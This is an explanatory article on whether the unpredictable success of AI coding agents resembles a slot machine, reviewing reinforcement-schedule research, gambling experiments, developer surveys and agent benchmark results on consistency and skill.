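# Unpredictable success in AI coding agents and users' overreliance on them

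## Coding agents, their users and the slot-machine comparison

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a goal in plain language, edits files, runs commands and tests, and reports back. It combines a language model, which generates text and code, with a program that carries out the file operations and commands that the model outputs. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and GitHub Copilot are among the most widely used. Some people build software by prompting an agent and read little or none of the code. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy named this vibe coding in February 2025, in a post where he described accepting every change without reading it.

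Coding agents often deliver exactly what the user asked for. They also fail, sometimes on requests that look no harder, and the user cannot predict when. Many developers compare this to playing a slot machine. The comparison reflects a worry that unpredictable success keeps people prompting for longer than they should and makes them worse at judging the results.

This worry applies to many people. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports, from a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, that 90% used agents at work weekly and 68% used them daily from May to July 2026. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) gives a lower figure of 59% for use at any frequency, up from 31% a year earlier, but its 1,100 respondents included executives, students and researchers as well as programmers. Of these respondents, 63% rarely or never let an agent run entirely on autopilot. Tools such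 as Lovable and Replit, which hide the code behind a chat window, are also bringing in users without a technical background, many of whom cannot check the code.

### One turn of work

Users work with an agent in turns. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) defines a turn as everything from the user's input to the agent's closing message. The program around the model sends it the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model then produces either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as one that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no further tool request. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

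Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the request "fix the failing tests" as an example. The agent runs the tests, reads the error output, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. For a bigger job, the user can ask for a plan first, and the agent then explores the project and proposes steps without editing the source files. The user can interrupt the agent at any time and restore edited files to an earlier state, but can't undo changes to a remote database or a live service this way.

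A setting determines how often the agent pauses for permission. In manual mode, the user decides on every file edit and command, and each decision is an action approval. In auto mode, the default in current versions of Claude Code, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, so the user may have nothing to decide between the first prompt and the agent's final message.

Users can easily read too much into that closing message, which shows only that the model has stopped requesting tools, not that the job is done. In the like-button example in Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands back the result, and the user then checks it by hand and writes the next prompt. If the button changes colour when clicked but never saves the like, a test that covers saving will fail, which makes the error a visible failure. Without such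 a test, the same error is a silent defect, and the closing message looks just as it would after a success.

The user can then accept the work as it stands, check it by reading the changes and clicking the button herself, prompt again, or take over and write the code by hand. Prompting again takes a sentence and a few minutes' wait, while carefully reading several hundred changed lines can take an hour. Newer features can automate part of this choice. In what Anthropic calls a goal-based loop, the user sets a condition and a limit, such as five tries, and a second model sends the agent back to work until the condition is met or the limit is reached. Because the software makes the repeated attempts, they are not evidence of the user's own persistence, beyond the limit she set.

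### Why the same request can succeed or fail

Some of the variation is due to chance. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, normally drawing each one at random from a probability distribution, so two runs of the same prompt can differ. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the basic limitations of these tools. In an agent, the differences can compound because each step starts from the results of the previous one. As a rough illustration, if a task took 50 steps and each had an independent 99% chance of going right, all 50 would go right in only about 60% of runs ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$). Real agents can do better because they rerun tests and repair what fails, but they can only repair errors that a test exposes.

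An agent's success also depends on the user's instructions. When two components of a program have similar names, a vague request can lead the agent to work on the wrong one, according to staff in Anthropic's *How Anthropic teams use Claude Code* (2025), a collection of working advice. Adding more instructions doesn't necessarily help, and Anthropic's *Best practices* warns that if a file of standing instructions is too long, the agent will ignore some of them.

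Missing context has a similar effect. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long session fills it. Claude Code then replaces the conversation with a summary, which Anthropic notes may omit detailed instructions from early in the session. As a result, the agent can stop following a rule it followed earlier, even though nothing in the user's latest prompt explains the change.

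How much supervision an agent needs also depends on the task. Anthropic's product team lets the agent work alone on peripheral features and prototypes but supervises it on core business logic. In one of the team's most successful unsupervised projects, a set of keyboard shortcuts for Claude Code, the agent working alone wrote about 70% of the final code. The team was using 2025 models, and the boundary between tasks that need supervision and tasks that don't has surely moved since, but users still have to guess where it lies for each task.

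When an agent fails, the result rarely shows the user why. If she was just unlucky, it makes sense to run the same prompt again. If the prompt was vague, she needs to rewrite it; if context was missing, she needs to supply a file; and if the task is beyond the agent, she needs to take over. Trying again is the easiest response. If she rewords the prompt and the second attempt works, she will probably credit the rewording, though the original prompt might have worked the second time too. The slot-machine comparison only partly fits, because a better prompt can improve the odds of success, while nothing a player does changes the odds of a spin. The user is therefore partly right to feel in control, but she has little means of finding out how much her prompts affect the results.

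### Where the comparison came from

Early on, the slot-machine comparison was used as practical advice. In 2025, data scientists at Anthropic recommended that users treat Claude Code "like a slot machine" for tedious restructuring of code. Users would save the current state, let the agent run for 30 minutes, then either accept the result or discard it and start again. The data scientists reasoned that starting over often works better than trying to fix the agent's mistakes. Used this way, the gamble is reasonable because the user limits the possible loss in advance and can reject the result.

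The darker version of the comparison grew out of *Agent Psychosis* (January 2026), in which the open-source developer Armin Ronacher describes what happened after a friend introduced him to Claude. He writes that he did not sleep and spent two months "excessively prompting the thing". He built many tools and felt great about a lot of them, but then found that he did not use them or that they did not work as he had thought. He calls the "dopamine hit" very real. As a project maintainer, he also receives pull requests (proposed code changes) that took a minute to generate and take an hour to review, and their senders are baffled when he rejects them. In the same post, he calls agents amazing and a huge boost to productivity. He writes about addiction but does not mention gambling.

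Ten days later, Rachel Thomas made that connection in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (Thomas, 2026). She starts from flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for full absorption in a task that matches one's skill and gives clear signs of how well one is doing. Gambling can absorb people just as fully without meeting either condition, and researchers call that state dark flow. Modern slot machines encourage it with losses disguised as wins. For example, a player stakes 20 cents and gets 15 back, and the machine plays celebratory noises despite the 5-cent loss. Thomas argues that vibe coding also fails to meet the conditions for flow. The user may learn only weeks later whether the code is any good, the match between challenge and skill is unclear, and the choices an agent offers give a misleading feeling of control. The visible activity and the quantity of code play the same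 role as the celebratory noises, so on this reading Ronacher's many unused tools were losses disguised as wins.

Thomas also cites a 2025 study by the research group METR, in which developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The study used tools from early 2025, so the same slowdown should not be assumed for present agents. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is the more durable finding, but it does not show that anyone kept prompting because the results were intermittent, or that anyone read less of the code. The essay's support for the link to gambling itself is one developer's story and a set of parallels. The parallels are good, and they made the idea easy to pass on. By April 2026 the trade press had its own phrase for it, in LeadDev's *The “just one more prompt” era is here* (2026), which describes a slot-machine effect that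 keeps developers working late into the night.

### Dependence, overreliance and addiction

People use "hooked" to describe several different conditions, and de Souza Santos and colleagues distinguish three of them. A hypothetical developer, Lena, can experience all three in a day.

Dependence is routine use of a tool because it is useful, by someone who mostly keeps control over that use. For example, Lena uses an agent to write tests and find her way around unfamiliar code. When the service goes down, she grumbles, switches to a search engine and gets half as much done.

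Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or checking it less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Suppose a coding agent reports that it has changed the code that issues refunds and that all tests pass, and a user adds the change to the live product without reading it. Even if the code turns out to be sound, she has relied on the agent too much, because she checked too little for a change that could cost customers money.

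Addiction is compulsive use that continues despite harm, with impaired control. A user might open a hobby project in the evening, plan to stop at ten and still be prompting her coding agent at two. She would be addicted only if this kept happening, her work or health suffered, and she had tried and failed to cut down.

De Souza Santos and colleagues surveyed 119 software practitioners about language-model tools in general, including agents. In written answers about an imagined day without the tools, 45 described slower or harder work, while 35 expected little or no effect. The survey also had ten tick-box questions about addiction-type behaviour, such as planning to use the tools less and failing to. On most of these, more than half of respondents chose "often" or "very often". The researchers give more weight to the written answers and conclude that dependence and overreliance are dominant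 and addiction is marginal. They may be right, but the evidence is weak in both directions. Nobody has validated the ten questions as a measure of addiction, and asking about one imagined day without the tools gives people little reason to mention signs of addiction such as lost sleep.

Their measure of overreliance is also loose. It includes turning to a model before documentation or colleagues, which about half the sample did often. Most respondents, however, would not put generated code into production without human review. A developer who asks the model first and then checks the answer is not overrelying on it in the sense that matters for Lena's refunds.

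### Two claims in one

The popular worry combines two claims. Claim A is that intermittent success makes people keep prompting, and claim B is that it makes them check less and judge less well. If intermittent success was the cause, Lena's hobby project is an example of A and her refund code is an example of B.

Someone may send a coding agent thirty prompts in an evening, unable to stop, and still read every line it returns. Sarkar and Drosos (2025) observed something close to this in *Vibe coding*. From 35 videos of programmers thinking aloud while doing what they called vibe coding, they analysed five in detail, about eight and a half hours in all. In long runs of prompting, the programmers regularly scanned the new code and tried out the application before prompting again, and they sometimes edited by hand. They came to trust the agent through repeated checking, but did not trust everything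 it produced. The sample is small, dates from early 2025 and includes no novices, and people probably check more when they have an audience than when they are alone at night. The videos also don't show whether intermittent success kept the programmers going.

The reverse case, overreliance without compulsion, is more ordinary. A developer prompts the agent once, glances at the passing tests and merges the change, which may bring users a defect that the tests missed.

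The two claims therefore need separate evidence. To test A, a researcher would hold the overall success rate steady, vary how predictably the successes arrive, and measure how long people keep prompting, particularly after the successes stop. This would test the effect of the reinforcement schedule, the rule that determines which responses are rewarded. Long hours of use would not be enough to establish A, because people also persist with tools that work well on average, and because another prompt takes so little effort. To test B, the researcher has to know where the errors are, perhaps by planting them, and then count how many users catch when the agent's reliability is steady and when it is erratic. Erratic reliability could affect this count in either direction, since an agent that fails visibly every so often might teach its users to check more.

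## How intermittent rewards keep behaviour going

Claim A rests on research that began with rats and pigeons. Around 1930, the American psychologist B. F. Skinner was running short of home-made food pellets for his rats, so he stopped rewarding every lever press and began rewarding at most one a minute. To his surprise, the rats pressed more. Carl Cheney tells the story in a foreword to *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), in which Skinner and his colleague Charles Ferster documented how animals behave when rewards come only some of the time.

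### Four schedules

Most of Ferster and Skinner's subjects were hungry pigeons that pecked a small plastic key for grain. Ratio schedules are based on the number of responses, and interval schedules are based on elapsed time. In either case, the requirement can be fixed or vary around an average.

| Schedule | Which response earns the reward | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every nth one, such as every 210th peck | Fast runs, with a pause after each reward |
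| Variable ratio | The nth one, where n varies unpredictably around an average | Fast, without a regular pause after each reward |
| Fixed interval | The first one after a set time, such as 10 minutes | Almost nothing after a reward, then faster and faster until the next |
| Variable interval | The first one after a time that varies around an average | Steady, and usually slower |

Skinner summarised these patterns for a wider audience in "The Experimental Analysis of Behavior", a 1957 article in *American Scientist*. He compared the fixed ratio to piecework pay in factories and called the variable ratio "the heart of all gambling devices and systems".

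Ratio schedules produce faster work than interval schedules because waiting never brings the reward any closer. On an interval schedule, the clock runs while the bird rests, so its first peck after a long pause is quite likely to bring food. Fast pecking also brings more food on a ratio schedule, but Ferster and Skinner tested whether the extra food alone explained the speed and found that it did not. They wired two boxes together so that each time a bird on a variable ratio got grain, a bird in the other box got grain for its next peck. By the eleventh session, the ratio bird averaged about two pecks a second and its partner fewer than one, although both received grain equally often.

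A second pair of birds behaved differently. When Ferster and Skinner switched one to the variable ratio, it slowed down, then failed to complete a run of 1,980 pecks in the remaining four hours of the session. It did better after more training on an interval schedule. Pigeons stop pecking altogether if the average ratio is too high, so the experimenters had to raise it gradually. Baum (2025), in *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules with a Molar View of Behavior*, still lists this collapse at low food rates among the basic facts that a theory of schedules must explain. Intermittent rewards can therefore sustain a lot of work, but only if they are frequent enough, especially early on.

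### Why gambling runs on a random ratio

Slot machines don't quite fit Skinner's description of gambling as a variable-ratio schedule. In the laboratory, the experimenter usually takes the required numbers of responses from a finite list, so the chance of a reward rises as unrewarded responses add up. Knapp (1997), in *Behaviorism and Public Policy*, points out that a slot machine has the same chance of paying out on every pull. If it used a true variable ratio, a player could count the losing pulls and bet more when a win was due, which would make it partly a game of skill.

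Psychologists call a schedule with a constant chance of reward a random ratio. If the chance is $p$, a reward takes $1/p$ responses on average, and the probability that the first one arrives on response $n$ is

$$P(n) = (1-p)^{n-1}p.$$

On a schedule called random ratio 20, for example, each response has a 5% chance of success. The average wait is 20 responses, but about one wait in 22 lasts longer than 60 ($0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$). A wait has no upper limit, and a long losing streak does not change the odds of the next response succeeding.

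The distinction between variable and random ratios matters for describing a slot machine accurately, but it may not matter much for behaviour. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* (James, O'Malley and Tunney, 2016) reports that studies comparing the two have not shown clear differences.

Skinner thought that a gambler's long-run gain or loss had almost no effect on whether she kept playing, because behaviour responds to immediate consequences. He also thought that the same schedule of intermittent rewards sustained inventors, scientists and artists. In a passage from *About Behaviorism* that the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces, he says that people usually attribute the high level of activity in these fields to "dedication rather than compulsion or irrationality". His objection to gambling, as Knapp reconstructs it, was that winning does not depend on doing anything useful.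 On this view, the schedule can explain why someone persists, but whether she should persist depends on what her persistence produces. This does not establish whether a coding agent's successes follow such a schedule.

### After the rewards stop

Behaviour that is rewarded only sometimes lasts longer after the rewards stop than behaviour that is rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect, where "extinction" means the decline of a behaviour that is no longer rewarded. For example, a person whose vending machine takes a coin and gives nothing may try once more and then walk away, while a slot-machine player may carry on after twenty losses in a row.

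Skinner's most dramatic example is a pigeon that pecked 73,000 times in four and a half hours after he stopped the food. The bird had been on a fixed ratio of 900 pecks per reward, so unpredictable rewards cannot explain its persistence.

Ferster and Skinner's own records give limited support to the idea that variable-ratio schedules produce the most persistence. Ferster and Skinner describe extinction after these schedules as fairly rapid. After rewards stopped, one bird that had averaged 173 pecks per reward made about 5,000 more at its usual speed, stopped abruptly, and then pecked in bursts with longer and longer pauses. After a variable-interval schedule, a bird made 18,000 pecks while gradually slowing down. These are single birds with different histories, so the comparison doesn't show which schedule produces the most persistence.

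A more general problem for claim A is that when researchers compare behaviour that is always rewarded with behaviour that is only sometimes rewarded, the rewards differ in both frequency and predictability. A fair test would compare a random ratio with a fixed ratio that gives rewards equally often. James and colleagues mention recent studies of this kind in which random ratios produced more persistence, particularly when rewards were very rare. In research on drug taking, however, *Unpredictable Drug Access and its Relevance for Substance Use Disorders* reports only a handful of experiments on unpredictable response requirements.

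### Three explanations of persistence

The simplest explanation is that people fail to notice that the rewards have stopped. Suppose an action has succeeded 90% of the time. Two failures in a row would have a probability of $0.1^2 = 0.01$ if nothing had changed, so they are strong evidence that something has changed. If the action has succeeded 30% of the time, two failures in a row have a probability of $0.7^2 = 0.49$, and it takes 13 for the probability to fall below 0.01 ($0.7^{13} \approx 0.0097$). Someone used to rare rewards therefore needs many more failures to learn that the rewards have ended, even if she reasons perfectly.

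| Usual chance of success | Failures in a row needed to bring the probability to 1% or less | Successes she would normally have had in that many tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 13 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 4.4 |

Persistence can also be explained by counting the expected rewards a person has missed, as in the right-hand column, instead of her failed tries. *Affective–associative two-process theory* (Lowe, Almér and colleagues, 2017) attributes this explanation to several earlier theorists. If a person gives up after missing about three expected rewards, she will stop after three or four tries when the usual success rate is 90% and after ten when it is 30%. By this measure, she is equally persistent in both cases. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because, in the table, the number of failures needed rises from 2 to 44 while the number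 of missing successes rises only from 1.8 to 4.4.

The psychologist Abram Amsel's frustration theory gives emotion a larger role. An animal that expects food and finds none becomes agitated. If it keeps going and finds food on the next attempt, it learns to associate the agitation with a coming reward, so failure becomes a cue to continue. An animal that has always found food has never learned this, so its first failures only discourage it.

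If people persist because they can't tell that the rewards have ended, a clear sign should stop them. The sign may not be enough if failure itself has become a cue to continue.

The effect is also less universal than textbooks suggest. It appears most consistently when separate groups receive constant and occasional rewards. When the same individual experiences both, results conflict. Lowe and colleagues examine two such experiments, in which different signals marked constant and occasional rewards. In one, by Kruse and Overmier, rats heard a sound and then chose between two levers. After one sound the correct lever always produced food, and after the other it did so half the time. Once the food stopped, the rats persisted longer in the choice that had been rewarded half the time. In the other experiment, by Svartdal, people saw a coloured light and had to work out that the correct response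 was to press two buttons in the reverse of the order shown on the screen. Under one colour the program always told them when they were correct, and under the other it did so only sometimes. After the feedback stopped, they persisted longer under the colour that had always brought it.

Svartdal suggested that experience with each schedule affects behaviour under the other, making people more persistent where rewards had been reliable and less persistent where they had been rare. In Lowe and colleagues' computer model, which reproduces both results, the difference depends on how many responses the subject can link to a missing reward. Under either explanation, someone who moves between reliable and unreliable sources of reward may not show the standard effect.

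### Prediction errors and dopamine

Popular accounts of persistence often mention dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The relevant theory concerns the reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward a person gets and the reward she expected. In the simplest learning model, her expectation $V$ moves after each try by a fraction $\alpha$ of this error:

$$\delta = r - V, \qquad V \leftarrow V + \alpha\delta.$$

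Let the reward $r$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let $p$ be the chance of success. After many tries, $V$ settles near $p$. A success then produces an error of $1-p$ and a failure an error of $-p$. Over time these cancel out, but the average squared error does not:

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

If an agent succeeds with probability $p$, the variance of the outcome is $p(1-p)$. It peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9 or 0.1. When success or failure is nearly certain, the outcome rarely surprises anyone by much.

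If people keep going because they haven't noticed a change in the success rate, they should persist longer when an activity succeeds 10% of the time than when it succeeds 50% of the time, because a change takes more failures to detect when success is rarer. This assumes they don't give up before learning that the activity can succeed at all. If surprise itself kept people going, persistence would instead be greatest at 50%.

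In animals, brief changes in the activity of dopamine neurons often track prediction errors, so dopamine plausibly plays a part in how people learn from uncertain rewards. But a prediction error is a learning signal, and the equations above do not imply that a large one makes anyone want to try again. Armin Ronacher was describing a feeling, rather than a measurement of dopamine, when he called the "dopamine hit" of prompting very real.

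Some animal research connects uncertainty with lasting changes in the brain. In *Chronic exposure to a gambling-like schedule of reward predictive stimuli can promote sensitization to amphetamine in rats*, researchers exposed rats to unpredictable rewards for 15 days and then tested their response to amphetamine, a drug that acts on the dopamine system. The results suggest that the exposure made this system more reactive. The researchers consider uncertainty the critical factor, but they call the support provisional. An earlier experiment, in which rats worked for their rewards over 55 days, produced a much larger effect, and the difference could be due to the longer exposure or to the work itself. They also say their experiments cannot show whether such schedules are valid models of gambling.

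In research on habits, a habit is a behaviour that continues even when its result has lost its value to the animal or person. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* discusses the finding that habits are harder to produce on variable-ratio schedules than on variable-interval schedules. On a ratio schedule, pressing a lever twice as fast earns twice as much, so the link between action and reward stays clear. That link is weaker on an interval schedule because, beyond some point, pressing faster earns nothing more. Jones, Spencer and colleagues (2024), in *Random interval schedule of reinforcement influences punishment resistance for cocaine in rats*, report that rats which keep taking cocaine despite electric shocks tend to have habits of this kind. If people form habits in the same way, a slot machine's ratio schedule is not the one most likely to produce automatic behaviour, and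 a gambler who keeps playing may simply still want to win.

### A slot machine in the laboratory

James and colleagues tested persistence directly in people, using small amounts of real money. They randomly assigned 122 participants from the University of Nottingham community (mean age about 23) to four groups. Each participant played a simulated three-reel slot machine and could choose to gamble or skip on every trial. The chance of winning was 70% for two groups and 30% for the other two. Within each pair, one group waited 3 seconds between trials and the other waited 10.

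A win paid between 10p and 30p, and a loss cost 3p. Participants played until they had £10 in the bank. Then, without telling them, the researchers made winning impossible for 50 further trials and counted how often each person still chose to gamble.

| Chance of winning before the wins stopped | Wait between trials | Gambles in the 50 losing trials |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 seconds | about 26 |
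| 30% | 3 seconds | about 19 |
| 70% | 10 seconds | about 6 |
| 70% | 3 seconds | about 8 |

These counts are the researchers' regression estimates for a participant with average scores for impulsivity and depression. After the machine stopped paying out, people with the lower win rate kept gambling for far longer. The effect was large, and the win rate explained about 42% of the variation that other factors in the analysis did not. While wins were still possible, though, people with the higher win rate gambled more often.

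The experiment is also relevant to the idea that surprise drives persistence. If outcomes count only as wins or losses, a 70% and a 30% chance of winning have the same variance, 0.21. The groups behaved very differently, so variance can't explain the gap, though the rarity of wins can.

Some of this persistence was rational. With an average prize of 20p and a loss of only 3p, a gamble was worth taking as long as the chance of winning was above 13%. By the same 1% standard as before, a player who started with that chance would need about 33 straight losses to conclude that it had fallen. Losing all 50 trials would have cost her £1.50.

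Another weakness of the design is that the people who persisted longest had probably practised about three times as much before the wins stopped. A gamble gained about 4p on average at the low win rate and 13p at the high one, so players starting from nothing would have needed roughly 250 gambles to reach £10 at the low rate and 75 at the high rate. James and colleagues also excluded three participants who treated £10 as a natural place to finish and stopped almost at once. All three came from the group with rare wins and long waits, so excluding them made that group look more persistent. No group won every time or at regular intervals, so the experiment compares two levels of unpredictable reward and can't show what unpredictability itself adds.

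More impulsive participants gambled for longer after the wins stopped, as did more depressed participants in the group with frequent wins and short waits. In a separate task, all participants judged how well a fictional drug worked, when patients recovered 80% of the time whether or not they took it. They overestimated its effect, but neither their earlier win rate nor the waiting time affected their judgments. The gambling schedule therefore changed how long participants kept gambling but had no measurable effect on their sense of control.

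### Speed of play

Many people assume that faster gambling games are more dangerous. A short gap between bet and result leaves little time for second thoughts, and slot machines have become faster over the years. James and colleagues cite earlier research linking shorter gaps to greater engagement.

Their own result was in the opposite direction, since among people who had won rarely, those with the longer wait gambled more during the losing trials. This effect was modest compared with that of the win rate. Waiting time had no overall effect, and it didn't change how often people gambled while they could still win. But the finding fits research on conditioning, in which animals often learn an association from fewer rewards if the trials are spread out.

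In their review *Understanding the psychology of mobile gambling*, James, O'Malley and Tunney (2016) argue that the long gaps typical of phone use could make mobile gambling riskier. They cite an experiment by Blaszczynski and colleagues in which longer breaks from a simulated slot machine were followed by stronger cravings to gamble. Other studies of breaks have had more encouraging results, but those breaks often came with messages that made gamblers think about their play, and the messages may explain the better results. Rules that slow play with pauses alone could therefore backfire.

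Evidence from real gambling is mixed. Lotteries have long gaps between bets and are among the most popular games, yet people see them as low-risk. Betting on a match while it is under way is associated with gambling problems, and some researchers have blamed its speed. But James and colleagues note that, in data from a betting site, people who bet this way placed fewer bets.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Speed affects both how many losing tries a person makes before stopping and how many tries fit into an hour. In the Nottingham experiment, the reels took 4.5 seconds to stop, so a person who gambled on every trial could play about 480 times an hour with the short wait and 250 times with the long one. A slow game can therefore lead to more tries after the wins stop and still cost a steady player less per hour. The research does not support a simple rule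 that faster feedback causes more persistence.

### From the laboratory to actual gamblers

Psychologists have often explained gambling by its intermittent rewards, but there is little evidence from human gamblers. James and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Horsley and colleagues, who found that after partial reinforcement, frequent gamblers took longer than recreational ones to stop responding once the rewards ended. Years of gambling may have made them more persistent, or persistent people may be more likely to become frequent gamblers. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* also judges extinction tests, the usual method, unreliable for showing whether near misses (losses that look close to wins) reinforce gambling.

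Most people who gamble do not become addicted. The mobile gambling review by James and colleagues estimates that about 2.3% of the world's population has problem or disordered gambling, and gives estimates of 0.4% to 0.9% for the United Kingdom. These figures come from surveys before 2017 and include people who never gamble, so the share among regular slot-machine players must be higher. But all slot-machine players face a random-ratio schedule, so the schedule alone can't explain why only some develop a problem. Impulsivity, low mood and playing a greater number of different games are all associated with greater risk.

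Persistence in a laboratory task is also much narrower than addiction. The Nottingham participants played in one sitting, mostly with money they had just won, and the losing phase ended automatically after 50 trials. Their choices show how long people will keep playing after they stop winning, but not whether they would have come back the next day or continued once playing began to harm them.

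## How far a coding agent's successes resemble a gambling schedule

The laboratory findings apply to coding agents only if an agent's successes roughly follow a random-ratio schedule, as a slot machine's wins do. Coding agents differ from slot machines in several ways.

| Feature | Slot machine | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | The same on every spin | Very different from task to task, and above 90% on many routine fixes |
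| Skill | No effect | Knowing the subject helps, but users can't easily tell how much |
| A run of failures | Leaves the odds unchanged | Suggests that the task is beyond the agent |
| Delay | Seconds | Minutes |
| Cost per try | A stake | Usage fees or part of a subscription, plus the user's time |
| Average return | A loss | Probably a gain for many users, though poorly measured |
| Source of the unpredictability | The manufacturer sets the odds | Mostly a by-product of how language models run |

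### Success rates in late 2026

The best agents now succeed nearly every time on routine programming. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects with automated tests that check each fix. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday coding, solved 93% to 95% of the easier tasks, depending on the harness (the program around the model). It also solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest tasks, which annotators had expected to take a person at least an hour.

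Results on these tasks probably overstate the agents' ability. Each task comes with a written description and ready-made tests, and because the projects are public, a model may have seen the real fix in training. Success rates are lower in *EverydayBench* (2026), which covers 77 everyday digital tasks such as looking things up, comparing options and building something. Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, completed 42 of them (55%), including 9 of the 13 building tasks.

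Long projects are harder still. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers 240 freelance projects, including animations, architectural designs and games, which had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours. An agent succeeds only if human judges find its work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, compared with 21.3% for Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The index leaves out back-end programming, which evaluators can't easily judge in a web browser, so it is a better guide to long and loosely specified work than to coding.

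An agent's results can become harder to predict as it improves. On the freelance projects, the success rate $p$ rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in a year, which raised the variance of the outcome, $p(1-p)$, from 0.024 to 0.242. Routine fixes are more predictable, with a success rate of 94% and a variance of 0.056.

### Luck and the choice of task

A success rate of 60% could mean that the agent has a 60% chance of solving each task, or that it always solves six tasks in ten and never solves the other four. Only the first would resemble a slot machine. Telling them apart requires running the same agent on the same task many times. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) did this with three open models on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

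Devstral-2, the strongest model tested, solved 63.5% of tasks on an average run. If every task had the same 63.5% chance of success on each try, five tries would produce at least one success on 99% of tasks ($1-0.365^5$) and five successes on only 10% ($0.635^5$). The actual figures were 76% and 49%. About half the tasks succeeded on all five tries, about a quarter failed on all five, and results on the remaining quarter varied by chance from try to try. The agent is more like a collection of slot machines, many of which always or never pay out, than a single machine with fixed odds.

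The user doesn't know which kind of task she has, so success can feel random to her even where a rerun would give the same result. This may be enough for claim A, since a reward only has to be unpredictable to the person receiving it. But a failure is also evidence about the task, because a task that has failed once is more likely than average to fail again.

Devstral-2 is well behind the best current models, which fail less often but are not necessarily more consistent on the tasks that remain difficult. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by running each one five times on every task in web research and customer service. It scores consistency on a task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate, so the score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds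 half the time. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. None of the tasks was ordinary software development, so these results may not apply to coding.

### Skill and the comparison with poker

In March 2026, users of the forum Hacker News argued over a post called "AI coding is gambling", in a thread that the site frontpage reproduces. One objected that "It's not gambling if you win most of the time", and compared coding with an agent to driving a car, which also carries some risk. Another said that, unlike slot-machine players, users can influence the results. Someone replied that poker also rewards skill, and many people who play it are gambling. A good poker player makes money on average, but nobody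 starts out good, and many players never learn why they win or lose.

Poker is a better comparison than slot machines, but it proves less than its supporters want. Another commenter complained that if the only point is that a person can learn to do it well, knitting would work just as well. Poker also involves luck, which can hide for a long time whether someone is playing well. To know whether this is also true of using coding agents, we need to know how much skill matters and whether users can see its effect.

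*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) is the largest study of the first question, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The study used a model to rate, from each transcript, the user's expertise in that particular task and whether they achieved their goal. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules her script must enforce. A session counted as a verified success only if the transcript also contained hard evidence, such as passing tests or work committed to the project.

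Novices achieved verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. They achieved at least partial success in 77% of sessions, compared with 91% to 92% for the others. These comparisons are between sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value. Most of the difference was between novice and intermediate users, and a background in software mattered less than knowledge of the task. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs achieved verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

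Skill therefore seems to matter, but the size of its effect is uncertain because the ratings of expertise and success overlap. The expertise rating depended partly on what the user asked Claude to verify. A user who asks for tests looks more expert, and passing tests also make her success verifiable. The rating also depended on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly for other reasons could make its user look like a novice. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone went on to use the code.

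The same study offers a little evidence against the idea that novices can't stop. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The least successful users were the most likely to give up, at least on that session. They may have come back the next day, or they may never have had enough success to become persistent.

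### The illusion of control

People have an illusion of control when they overestimate how much their actions affect an outcome. Thomas quotes Csikszentmihalyi on roulette players who "develop elaborate systems to predict the turn of the wheel". Users of coding agents do have some influence over the outcome, so their mistake would be to overestimate it.

Liu and Han reran each model with nothing changed to measure how often results change by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun typically changed 13% of outcomes from pass to fail or the reverse, the same share as switching to a different harness. The tasks that only one particular harness solved also changed from one run to the next. When a developer succeeds after switching tools, the reason may therefore be the second try rather than the new tool. There were exceptions, including one model that did 8 to 9 points worse on the easier tasks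 with one particular harness.

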